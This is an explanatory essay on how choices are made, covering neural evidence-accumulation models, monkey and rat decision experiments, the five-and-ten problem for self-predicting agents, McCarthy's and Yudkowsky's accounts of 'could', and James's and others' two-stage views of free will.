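A single total that moves between two bounds is convenient mathematically, but a brain has no obvious place to keep it. Many models use one group of neurons for each option and have the groups inhibit each other. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* describes a version called the leaky competing accumulator. In a simplified form, the activity of the two groups changes at these rates, with noise added to each:

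rate of x₁ = I₁ − k·x₁ − w·x₂

rate of x₂ = I₂ − k·x₂ − w·x₁

I₁ and I₂ are the inputs that favour the two options, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and w is the strength of the inhibition. Subtracting the second line from the first shows how the lead, x₁ − x₂, changes:

rate of the lead = (I₁ − I₂) + (w − k) · (x₁ − x₂)

If inhibition and leak are equally strong, the last term disappears and the lead follows the drift-diffusion model, with a drift of I₁ − I₂. If inhibition is stronger, any lead tends to grow, like the ass's distance from the midpoint, because the group that is ahead suppresses the other group, which then inhibits the leading group less.

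Bogacz and colleagues analysed six models of choice between two options and showed that all but one can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making Can Be Reduced to a One-Dimensional Nonlinear Diffusion Equation* reports a similar result for more detailed models of neurons. Simple formulas can therefore approximate quite different mechanisms well, so we may not be able to tell which mechanism a brain uses from choices and reaction times alone.

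*Value-based decision making via sequential sampling with hierarchical competition and attentional modulation* (Colas, 2017) compared several of these mechanisms using choices between snacks. Hungry volunteers rated 70 foods and then had three seconds to choose from each pair, knowing they would have to eat one of their chosen foods at the end. Models with competition between groups of neurons fitted the choices and reaction times better than a simple race or the standard drift-diffusion model. The best model included attention and had inhibition at two levels, between the signals for the foods' values and between the running totals of those signals. This suggests that mutual inhibition matters for preferences as well as perception, although Colas inferred it from behaviour rather than observing it in neurons.

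### How a monkey stops deliberating

Much of the evidence from neurons comes from monkeys that watch moving dots. Some dots drift left or right while the rest move randomly, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (2012) reports that neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the cortex, fired faster and faster before the monkey looked towards their preferred target. Their firing rate rose more steeply when the motion was stronger but reached about the same level just before the eyes moved, as we would expect if the brain were adding up evidence until the total reached a bound.

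Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, investigated what detects that the total has reached the bound. They recorded from two monkeys that could respond whenever they were ready. With the strongest motion, the monkeys made no mistakes and took less than half a second on average. With the weakest, they chose almost at random and took more than a second. On some trials the dots had no overall direction, and the experimenters rewarded either answer half the time. The monkeys then had two equally good options, much like Buridan's ass, but they soon chose one.

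The researchers recorded at the same time from the intraparietal area and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Averaged over many trials, activity in the two areas looked similar. On single trials, activity in the intraparietal area wandered upwards like a drift-diffusion process, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts. A large burst began about 150 milliseconds before the eyes moved. On 10.4 per cent of trials, the colliculus also produced smaller bursts that no eye movement followed, and the decision continued.

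The researchers hypothesized that the colliculus applies the bound to the total in the cortex. To test this, they inactivated part of the colliculus on one side of the brain with the drug muscimol. If this raised the bound for looking to the opposite side, the monkeys should choose that side less often and take longer when they did. They should also become more sensitive to the motion, because they would be deciding on more evidence. All three happened. The estimated bound for that side rose by 31.9 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent after an injection of salt water. Neurons in the cortex also reached a higher average firing rate before decisions ended, 26.4 spikes a second instead of 20.6.

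A slower eye movement can't explain all of this. The drug delayed simple eye movements by about 0.05 seconds, but decisions in favour of the affected side by 0.18 seconds. The model also needed its drift shifted away from that side, so the drug affected more than the bound.

In the simple model with no drift, moving one option's bound from 1 to 1.319 lowers that option's chance of winning from 50 to 43 per cent and lengthens the mean decision time by about a third, even though the evidence is as balanced as before. Which of two equal options wins can therefore depend on the mechanism that ends the decision. A higher bound for one option can cause the other to be chosen without being a reason to choose it.

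The model Stine and colleagues fitted also let the bounds move closer together over time, which shortens the longest decisions. Lamport's principle still applies, because even if the bounds met at a deadline, the brain would have to distinguish a total just above zero from one just below it.

Stine and colleagues note that their recordings don't show whether activity in the cortex directly triggers the bursts. They also doubt that the colliculus ends every kind of decision. They think it more plausible that each decision ends in the circuits that will carry it out, so other circuits would end a decision to sign a contract or turn a steering wheel.

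### When a rat makes up its mind

In the dots task, the monkeys moved their eyes as soon as they had decided, so it is hard to separate the commitment from the movement. Luo, Kim and colleagues used a task with a delay in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025). Twelve rats kept their heads still and listened to clicks from loudspeakers on their left and right. When the clicks ended, they could get a drink of water by turning to the side that had produced more of them. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper region connected to it.

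They analysed the recordings with a method that assumed no particular model of decisions, and found two phases. At first, the clicks largely determined how the neurons' combined activity changed. Later, the clicks had little effect, and the activity changed mostly under its own dynamics, in a different direction. The researchers proposed that the rat commits to its choice when the first phase switches to the second.

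They then built a simpler model that could estimate when the switch happened on each trial. If the switch marks commitment, clicks before the estimated time should influence the rat's choice and clicks after it should not. The influence of the clicks did drop abruptly to zero at that time. The switch came at very different times on different trials, sometimes more than a second before the rat moved. When the researchers lined up the trials by the start of the clicks instead of by the switch, the abrupt drop became a smooth curve.

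The model detected a switch in only 34.7 per cent of trials, and the test of the clicks included only about 17 per cent of trials, those with switches well away from the start and end of the sound. The rats may have remained undecided in many of the trials without a detected switch, which would fit their lower accuracy on those trials, but the method may also have missed some commitments. Luo and colleagues inferred the switch from recordings and did not alter it, so we can't yet say that it causes the rat to ignore later clicks.

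Even so, the experiment usefully separates two parts of commitment. A decision has to stop responding to new evidence, and it also has to trigger a movement. These happened almost together in the monkeys but could be more than a second apart in the rats. The courier might settle on the short road while still loading the van and turn out of the depot ten minutes later.

*Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics in premotor cortex* (2023) reports that activity in monkeys' premotor cortex before a stimulus appeared predicted how quickly they would respond but not which option they would choose. So the brain's state before the evidence arrives can matter without favouring one option, unlike in the example of habit.

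### Do goods compete, or actions?

In the fourth step of the claim, an agent carries out the option it has ranked highest, but an option could be a thing the agent wants or a movement that would get it. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain mechanisms of economic choice, disagree about which of these the brain compares. On the good-based model, associated with Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, the brain compares the values of the goods on offer and then works out how to get the winner. On the action-based model, it compares possible movements directly, as in Cisek's theory of competing actions, which is known as affordance competition. (An affordance is an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer, such as a handle within reach.)

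Under the good-based model, the courier compares the two roads and then works out which way to turn at the gate. Under the action-based model, turning left and turning right compete directly, and the expected travel times strengthen one or the other. The good-based model follows the order of the four steps more closely. The action-based model combines ranking the options with carrying one out, so it leaves less to explain about how she commits to one.

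*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (2022) supports the action-based model for choices between movements. The same cells in the premotor and motor cortex were involved in both deciding and moving, rather than forming a separate group for each. While the decision was open, their combined activity stayed within a narrow set of patterns and changed with the evidence and with growing urgency. At commitment, as one option won, it shifted to a very different set of patterns. Stine and colleagues, by contrast, found that the cortex and the colliculus had different roles, but the tasks and brain regions were not the same in the two studies, so both findings may be right.

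The snack experiment offers some support for the good-based model. In one of its conditions, volunteers pressed the space bar as soon as they had chosen and only then learned whether to answer with a hand or a foot. They had 0.8 seconds to answer, a limit meant to stop them from deliberating further. If they had already decided by then, as Colas intended, they had done so without knowing exactly which movement they would make. But each food was on the left or the right of the screen, so they could still have been choosing a side.

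Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, rejects the common view that the good-based model is winning. He argues that explaining real-world choices requires assumptions from the action-based model. He also objects to defining economic choice as a comparison of goods, because this would arbitrarily exclude many decisions from economics. The courier's journey illustrates why one model may not be enough. If both roads start with the same left turn, choosing between left and right at the gate can't determine which road she takes. But when a lorry pulls out in front of her, she probably swerves without comparing two imagined futures.

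### Where the drift comes from

The accumulation model explains fairly completely how one of two equal options can win. Noise pushes one option's total towards a bound while inhibition suppresses the other's, and the first total to reach the bound determines the choice. The outcome therefore has a cause, though critics may object that an option picked by noise wins by luck. The model explains much less about how options are ranked, because it takes the drift (the average rate of accumulation) as given.

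For the moving dots, there is a good reason to count some evidence more than other evidence. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed a test that weighs each observation by how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. An observation twice as probable under leftward as under rightward motion adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the total for left. Bogacz and colleagues explain that, among all methods with the same error rates, this test needs the fewest observations on average. The drift then depends on facts about the dots, given that the monkey is trying to report their direction. The monkey tries to do this because the experimenters reward correct answers with juice.

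Whether someone wants an apple or an orange depends on the person, so the answer can't be checked against an external standard, as it can when the question is which fruit they are looking at. In the snack experiment, the values came from the volunteers' own ratings, and the model didn't explain why anyone gave crisps a 4 and raisins a 1. Similarly, the same forecasts give the two couriers drifts with opposite signs, because a recollection of a 25-minute trip counts in favour of the long road for the courier with the deadline and slightly against it for the one who wants speed.

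What tips the choice may also be a poor guide to whether the option will satisfy the agent. In *Value-Based Decision Making*, Suri, Gross and McClelland describe an experiment in which pigeons that saw a key light up before food arrived began to peck the key, although pecking it prevented the food from coming. In the researchers' simulation, the lit key activated the idea of food, which activated approach, and no part of the model needed to value the results of pecking. In another experiment, people whose social security numbers ended in higher digits were willing to pay more for the same goods. Suri and colleagues use such cases to argue against the usual view that agents represent the options, value them and then select the best. In their model, choices emerge from many connected units that influence one another in both directions.

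A defender of the four-step claim could reply that these are failures of choice, and that a pigeon would stop pecking if it predicted the result. That is reasonable for the pigeon, but accumulation works the same way whether a prediction or a mere association supplies the drift, so reaching a bound can't be what makes a decision depend on predicted states.

For people, asking why the evidence counts may eventually lead back to picking. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that picking, rather than choosing, may underlie what we are at the core of our being. If the courier's preference for speed began with something she once picked, we could explain how she came to prefer speed, but she would have had no reason to acquire that preference instead of another.

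## An agent that can predict its own choice

Step 2 of the four-step claim requires a prediction for every option, including those the agent won't take. The van's look-ahead program can do this easily, because its map contains the bridge and the tunnel but not the program itself. A more knowledgeable agent might also model its own workings. It could then predict that it would take the long road, but step 2 would still require it to predict the result of an act it knew it wouldn't perform.

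Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that takes in his button presses and returns pictures, so he can consider what each press would do without thinking about himself. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve, and so is her choice. Since she takes only one action, it isn't clear what it means for that action to be better than the actions she doesn't take.

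### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. A is the agent's output, and U is the universe's output.

- The universe returns 10 if A = 10, and 5 if A = 5.
- The agent spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

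If the agent searches long enough for proofs, it always takes the five, although we would expect it to find none that favours the five and so to take the ten by default. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable, and the agent's search is long enough to find a proof.
2. The agent then has a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it returns 5.
3. The universe returns 5 in response, so the first half of P is true.
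4. Since A = 5, the statement "A = 10" is false. In standard logic, an if-then sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part, so the second half of P is true too.
5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

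Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If a system's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so "if P is provable, then P" holds for every sentence P. Yet the system can prove that statement only when it can already prove P.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove both "if S is provable, then P" and "S is provable", so it can prove P. We have assumed that P is true if it is provable, so P follows. This argument proves "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. So S is provable, and P follows.

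The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out the five-and-ten argument in symbols and questions its validity. The second step seems the most doubtful, because a proof might exist but be too long for the agent to find. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed, so limiting the search doesn't by itself remove the problem.

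The agent makes no logical error, but it mistakenly treats "if A = 10 then U = 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the ten. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. More thought won't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees the payoff.

The same difficulty arises with probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of an act depends on how probable each outcome is given that act. If the agent is certain it won't take the ten, the probability of getting ten dollars given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that decision theory therefore needs an account of counterpossibles, or logically impossible suppositions. They discuss two approaches, one based on graphical models and the other on searching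 for proofs.

People don't seem to get stuck like this. Someone who knows she will take the ten might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five", which is an odd prediction, but she still takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to lose money this way. They use the case because it has almost no other complications. The agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum.

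### Repairs that keep the agent inside

The program above favours the five by treating the ten as a default. A fairer program would act on the first proof it found that either bill was better. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can be short too, and don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replaced the universe with a complicated program that provably did the same thing, the shortest proof would be a misleading one. The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* also says that in more complicated universes, a misleading proof is more likely to come first.

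Another idea is for the agent to check, before predicting the result of taking each bill, that taking it is consistent with what the agent knows. A comment on the post *agency and the unreliable autonomous car* explains that no option would ever pass this check. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, let alone its consistency with an added assumption.

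A little uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty about its own act makes the probabilities conditional on each act well defined, but they may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If it turns right, it is probably insane, so turning right looks terrible. If that is why it turns left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

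A stricter repair, known as playing chicken with the universe, is to have the agent first look for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and take that bill if it finds one. The universe's code implies that if A = 10 then U = 10. If the system also proved the misleading sentence "if A = 10 then U = 0", it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, making that conclusion false, so a sound system can't prove the misleading sentence.

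This works only if the agent searches far enough for proofs about its own choice and can prove what each bill really pays. In a universe too complicated for that, the misleading sentence might not contradict anything else the agent can prove. The rule is also dangerous if the agent's axioms are faulty, because it would force a van that wrongly "proved" it would never drive off the bridge to do so.

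Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* discusses machines designed to defy any prediction they are shown. Such a machine can be fully deterministic, yet nobody can correctly tell it what it will do. If an agent instead goes along with predictions, whoever makes them can control its choice by selecting which one to reveal.

With forced exploration, the agent relies on experience instead of proofs. It takes each act with at least a small probability, and if it meets similar problems often enough, it learns what each act leads to. An agent that takes the $5 instead of the $10 once in every hundred rounds averages $9.95 a round. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is a milder version of the chicken rule,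 in which the agent does something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

The greater problem with exploration is that an act can have different results when it is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A theft that happens as a rare random experiment might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't foresee it or excuses it as a one-off. An applicant whose normal policy was to steal wouldn't get the job. Exploration therefore gives the agent accurate information about stealing at random, when it needs to know what would happen if stealing were its policy.

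### Cutting the wire

An outside observer can easily solve the five-and-ten problem by disconnecting the agent from the universe, feeding in a 5 and then a 10, and seeing which pays more. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, used this method to define what an agent can do. His *Free Will – Even for Robots* (2000) represents the world as a system of connected machines. To find out whether one machine can achieve a result, he cuts its output lines and asks whether any sequence of signals on those lines would bring it about.

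In his example, machine 2 keeps a running total that starts at 0 and never falls. At the first step, machine 1 sends it a 2 and machine 3 sends nothing, so the total goes straight to 2 and is never 1. Machine 1 can make the total 1, since sending a 1 at the first step would do so, but it won't. Machine 3 can't, because anything it sends only adds to the 2. The whole system is deterministic, yet "can but won't" and "can't" describe different facts about it. (McCarthy credits the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.)

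What an agent can do depends on where we cut. If we cut at a person's joints, they can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, they can't jump over a building, but they can ride a unicycle even if they have never learned to. McCarthy suggests that the everyday meaning of "can" is closest to a cut at an imaginary "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. With that cut, someone can't dial a telephone number they don't know.

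A Martian might even group everyone's heads into one machine and their bodies into another. McCarthy replies that very few systems can be divided into parts that exchange so little information, and that those systems rarely have a second such division. He concludes that our usual division of the world into people and things is very probably the right one. This seems convincing for two couriers in separate vans, but less so when the environment contains a copy of the agent. If two identical programs play a game, cutting one's output wire doesn't change the other's output. The method then predicts what would happen if the two programs acted differently, although they never do.

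The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks people ordinarily evaluate each option as if it came from outside in this way. In his example from *The Mystery of Agency*, Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. He would take the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to take it. We consider what would follow from taking the limousine and ignore what would have led him to take it. The agent that feared cosmic rays went wrong by reasoning backwards from its act to a likely cause.

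This way of evaluating options is awkward for anyone who believes in deterministic laws. Suppose Jocasta believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and she wants to answer truthfully. "Yes" is the right answer. But if she had said "no", either those laws would have failed, in which case "no" would have been true, or the whole past would have been different. We want to keep the laws and the past fixed while changing her answer, but determinism makes that impossible.

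Schwarz explains the habit by considering how we would design a robot. We would give it information about what its commands are likely to cause, but not about what causes the commands. Otherwise the robot might choose a command because it preferred the past associated with that command. With this design, the robot's commands would seem to have no causes, although they have ordinary ones. On this account, the agent only needs to leave out the causes of its choices when it compares them, which doesn't require believing anything false about those choices.

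### What "could" means in a search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, defends a similar view of possibility in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). He argues that you can make a choice even if it was physically impossible for you to choose differently. A simple planning program starts from its present state and labels as reachable every state it can find a way to reach. It treats its own acts as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. For example, if you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, you can break the window.

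According to *Possibility and Could-ness*, people experience this label as being able to do something. "I could" is short for "I could reach this state by taking that action, if I wanted". Someone standing on a cliff can therefore truthfully say that they could jump, even if it is physically impossible for their brain to decide to. The possibility is part of the person's model of the world and doesn't correspond to any arrangement of particles.

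One commenter objected that this adds nothing, since we could equally say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to. The comparison leaves out the label's role in a search, which Mars doesn't perform. A planner that failed to label the tunnel as reachable would never turn towards it. Another commenter, Scott Aaronson, noted that a search might never list many of the things a person could do. Yudkowsky's account can treat single acts as reachable without listing them, but is less clear about long plans that nobody has thought of.

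McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. First, the agent works out what each option would lead to, using a theory that leaves its act open. Then a deterministic rule selects the option with the preferred result. If one act would leave "greedy John" with $2 million and another with $1 million, the first stage produces both results and the second selects the act that leaves him with $2 million. McCarthy adds that a program that looks up its noughts-and-crosses moves in a table has no free will in this sense, even if it plays exactly like a program that compares moves.

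He proposed a test in which an ape pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or right, and six baffles then deflect it to the ape or to a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting the prize's path. This is a stronger test than one with a single fork, where the ape could learn which side to push for each setting.

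### Does the search need ignorance?

Both writers connect possibility with not yet knowing the answer. McCarthy writes that a program which decides by reasoning "does not know (has not computed) in advance what it will do", so it can reasonably treat every output as possible. Yudkowsky holds that an algorithm can't determine which output it will produce until it has finished running.

This is true of knowledge that comes from running the algorithm, but an agent may have other evidence. A courier who has taken the long road on 500 similar mornings can predict over breakfast that she will take it again. She can still compare the roads when she reaches the depot. We could also add a note to the van's database saying that the van will turn left. The look-ahead program would still calculate 10 for left and 7 for right, because the calculation doesn't use the note.

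It is also not enough for the agent to be ignorant of its choice. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent hasn't computed its choice when it begins its search, but it still takes the five because its predictions of what each bill pays can depend on which bill it takes. The search therefore needs to evaluate each act without using information about whether the agent will perform it. Ignorance can keep that information out, and so can cutting the connection that carries it into the predictions.

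Vladimir Nesov, a reader of Yudkowsky's post, raised a related problem for agents that choose by predicting their own acts. If predictions are judged only by confidence, the agent can confidently predict some easy act and then perform it, much like the agent that settles in a dark room.

### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Some philosophers think that deliberation rules out even an uncertain forecast of one's own choice. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts an agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, a courier who is still deciding can't assign a 60 per cent probability to taking the short road.

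One of their arguments concerns bets. If a probability is the price at which someone would bet, we should be able to find the courier's probabilities by offering her tickets. Suppose the long road is worth £5 more to her than the short one. She would pay almost £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if she takes the long road, since she can then take it. But she would also pay almost £95 for a ticket that pays £100 if she takes the short road. These prices correspond to probabilities of 1 and 0.95, which can't both be right because they add up to more than 1. The prices depend on what she would do to win, so they don't measure what she expected to do before she was offered the tickets.

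Wlodek Rabinowicz examined this argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that deliberation need not exclude such forecasts. Alan Hájek also rejected Levi's view, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). I think the critics have the better case. A bet that changes what the courier does is a bad way to measure her expectations, just as a hot thermometer is a bad way to measure the temperature of a drop of water, but this doesn't show that she has no expectations.

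Levi and Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be useless. The expected utility of the short road depends on how likely a jam is if she takes it, and her probability of taking it doesn't appear in the formula. That is true in ordinary cases, but James Joyce, another critic of Levi, has studied cases where an agent's forecast of her own act matters. Suppose two roads are otherwise equal, and a rival has already blocked the one he expected the courier to take. He is right nine times in ten. If q is her probability of taking the short road, the probability that he has blocked it is

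0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If she is 80 per cent sure of taking the short road, the probability that he has blocked it is 0.74, so the long road looks better. The long road starts to look worse as she becomes more inclined to take it. The roads look equally good only at q = 0.5. Her forecast of her own choice is evidence about the world, and a causal decision theorist would say she should use it.

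Levi also worried that if the courier is certain she will choose the best option, and knows which one it is, the others no longer seem open to her and advice to choose the best becomes empty. Yudkowsky's distinction provides an answer, because a road she is certain not to take is still one she could take if she wanted. But certainty does cause trouble for theories that use conditional probabilities, as the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem shows. This supports the claim that some ways of calculating an option's value fail once the agent is certain not to take it, which is a weaker claim than Levi's or Spohn's.

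### What is an option, exactly?

Even an agent with no forecast of its choice needs some way to describe its options. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that no ordinary proposition describes one adequately. He considers several conditions, including these:

- the agent has some available decision that would make the proposition true;
- every act the agent can perform corresponds to an option, so different acts need different options;
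- the agent could rationally become certain of the proposition just by making a decision.

Suppose you find a blueberry bush, but you think its berries might be poisonous tutsan berries. You can make "I eat a blueberry" true, but if it counted as an option, its expected utility would ignore the risk of poison. "I eat a berry from this bush" is better, but it still requires your arm to work. Schwarz gives small credence to being a brain in a vat without arms, and would dislike that. If "I raise my arms" were an option, its expected utility would be higher because it rules out this possibility, although wanting to have arms is no reason to raise them.

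Weaker descriptions avoid these assumptions but don't distinguish between similar acts. An experienced marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and his rifle, and has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. "I shoot at the target" covers too many of these positions. But deciding couldn't make him certain of a precise description of one position, because he doesn't know the angles of his joints.

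Many philosophers would say that the marksman really chooses to try, or to intend, to shoot in a certain way. Schwarz replies that the same difficulties arise. The marksman would need thousands of distinct intentions, and he could be unsure which he had formed, or whether he was able to form it.

Jeffrey suggested treating an option as a set of probabilities, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. If a robot learns that the floor may be slippery, its chance of moving left might fall to 0.5. The robot needs a way to work out these probabilities for each command it can send to its motors.

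His solution is to add an element to the agent's probabilities for each decision it can make. These elements are labels with no descriptive content, so a label X doesn't mean "I move left" or "I send a current down the red wire". The agent learns from experience that choosing X usually makes it move left, but less reliably on a slippery floor. When it chooses X, it becomes certain of X, but of nothing about the outside world. The transition models in ordinary planning programs work roughly this way, with motor commands as the labels.

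These labels would also block the misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem. They are logically independent of every ordinary proposition, so the agent can't use a fact about its own program to prove that it won't choose X. If it has learned that X brings five dollars and Y brings ten, it chooses Y. But the designer imposes this independence. If the agent knows its own code, that code may well determine which label it will choose, and the agent has to disregard this when it compares the labels.

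The labels don't solve every case. Suppose a demon watches your brain and will strike you down if he sees that you are about to decide to turn left. Your model still contains a label for turning left, but you can't choose it. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only where agents have full control over their decisions. He is more worried that he might also have to exclude agents who merely suspect there is a demon. The suspicion seems to be a reason not to decide to turn left, but it can't count as one in the theory, because if a demon would prevent every such decision, the probability that he strikes you, given that you have decided to turn left, is zero.

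## Who or what chooses between William James's two streets

A planning program can treat every option as reachable while it compares them, even if its code already fixes which one it will take. William James had a stronger sense of possibility in mind in "The Dilemma of Determinism", an 1884 lecture to Harvard divinity students. He pointed out that he could walk home by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street, and asked his audience to suppose that both were really possible.

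James then asked his audience to imagine the same evening twice. First he walks along Divinity Avenue. Then the powers that govern the universe wipe out ten minutes and put him back at the door of the hall exactly as he was, and this time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist has to hold that one of these walks was impossible all along. James challenged them to say which, since either would look natural to anyone watching.

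James's challenge is weaker than it sounds, because a determinist can reply that the impossible walk looks natural only to people who, like a passer-by, can't see the details in James's brain that rule it out. James didn't claim to have proved anything. He thought no evidence could settle the matter, because facts about what happened can't show whether something else could have happened. He used "chance" to mean only that nothing else in the world guarantees an event beforehand, so a chance event could be sensible or mad.

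### Chance first, choice second

In a two-stage model of free will, chance helps to produce the options or reasons that come to mind, and the agent's character and values then select among them. Information Philosopher's *Two-Stage Models of Free Will*, a chapter whose writer defends such a model, counts James as the first person to separate chance from choice. The poet Paul Valéry similarly described invention as the work of two people, one who makes up combinations and another who recognises which of them matter.

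Daniel Dennett's 1978 version is probably the clearest. When an agent faces an important decision, a series of considerations comes to mind, and chance partly determines which ones. The agent dismisses some as irrelevant and reasons from the rest. Suppose James prefers Divinity Avenue by 2 points because it is quieter. On 40 per cent of evenings, he remembers before leaving that a friend on Oxford Street has a book for him, which adds 3 points to Oxford Street. Chance plays no part once the thoughts have occurred to him, so he takes Oxford Street on those evenings and Divinity Avenue on the others.

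In a less promising account of the role of chance, the physicist Arthur Compton had imagined an amplifier connected to sticks of dynamite, so that a single quantum event could set off an explosion or prevent it. Karl Popper objected that this is nothing like a rational decision. By 1977 he was comparing new ideas to genetic mutations, which are partly random but then undergo selection.

| | Where chance enters | What produces the choice |
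|---|---|---|
| Popper | The possibilities that the brain proposes | A procedure that eliminates the unacceptable ones |
| Dennett | The considerations that come to mind | Reasoning from the considerations the agent keeps |
| Alfred Mele | The thinking that leads to a judgement about what is best | That judgement, by ordinary causation |
| Robert Kane | The choice itself, when the agent is torn | The agent's efforts on behalf of competing motives |

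James probably did not have a two-stage model in mind in this lecture. As he stands at the door, both streets have already occurred to him, and he asks his audience to imagine that he chooses differently with everything else the same. His example puts chance in the choice itself, as Kane does.

Kane thinks two-stage models don't go far enough. In these models, chance supplies some of the factors that together determine the choice, so the agent controls none of those factors at the time of choosing. He therefore looks to a few "self-forming" decisions. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting wants to stop and help someone, but she is ambitious and also wants to keep going. She tries to make each choice, and nothing determines beforehand which effort will succeed. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

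### A thousand replays

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen later imagined replaying a choice many times over. Suppose God returns the universe to the moment before James chooses, a thousand times, and James takes Divinity Avenue on 600 of the replays and Oxford Street on 400. Tse, in *Two Types of Libertarian Free Will are Realized in the Human Brain*, sets out the argument from luck, which goes like this in James's case:

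1. On every replay the world is exactly the same up to the choice, including James's character and reasons.
2. He takes Divinity Avenue on some replays and Oxford Street on others.
3. Nothing before the choice, therefore, accounts for his taking one street rather than the other.
4. The difference is a matter of luck, so he isn't responsible for it.

James's choice of street has little moral importance, but van Inwagen also described a thief deciding whether to steal from a church's poor box. The thief wants the money, but he promised his dying mother that he would live morally. If he steals in 400 out of a thousand replays, it seems unfair to blame him just because this is one of the 400. Neil Levy, who denies that anyone has free will, adds that appealing to the thief's character doesn't avoid the problem, because the character he started with was also a matter of luck.

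Dennett's model places the luck earlier, in whether James remembers the book. If God goes back to just after James remembers it, James takes Oxford Street every time. If God goes back a few minutes further, James's route varies again, because he may not remember the book. Mele replies that people can still control how they respond to a thought that reached them by chance. This is reasonable when someone can weigh the thought and reject it, but it helps less in this example, where remembering the book is enough to change James's route.

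### Why this street rather than that one

Step 3 of the argument depends on what it takes to answer "why P rather than Q?" Philosophers call the answer a contrastive explanation, and it usually cites a difference between the two cases. Paresis, for example, is a brain disease that develops in a minority of people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis explains why Smith has paresis and his uninfected neighbour doesn't, but not why Smith has it and Brown, who also had syphilis, doesn't.

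Causes that only raise a probability have the same limit. Suppose an open bookshop on Divinity Avenue raises the probability that James goes that way from 0.5 to 0.9. The shop explains why he goes that way on about 900 replays in a thousand instead of 500. It also helps explain why he went that way tonight but not last week, when the shop was shut. But it can't explain why he took Divinity Avenue on the 17th replay and Oxford Street on the 18th, because the shop was open both times.

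A more lenient standard would let anything that favours P over Q explain why P happened rather than Q, so the bookshop would explain the walk along Divinity Avenue on the 17th replay. But this standard gives no explanation in the cases that make the luck argument persuasive. When James takes Oxford Street at odds of nine to one against, or either street at even odds, nothing on balance favoured the street he took.

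If noise in James's neurons tips the decision, the two replays do differ, because different fluctuations occur after they begin. But nothing earlier explains why those fluctuations differed, and James didn't produce them for a reason.

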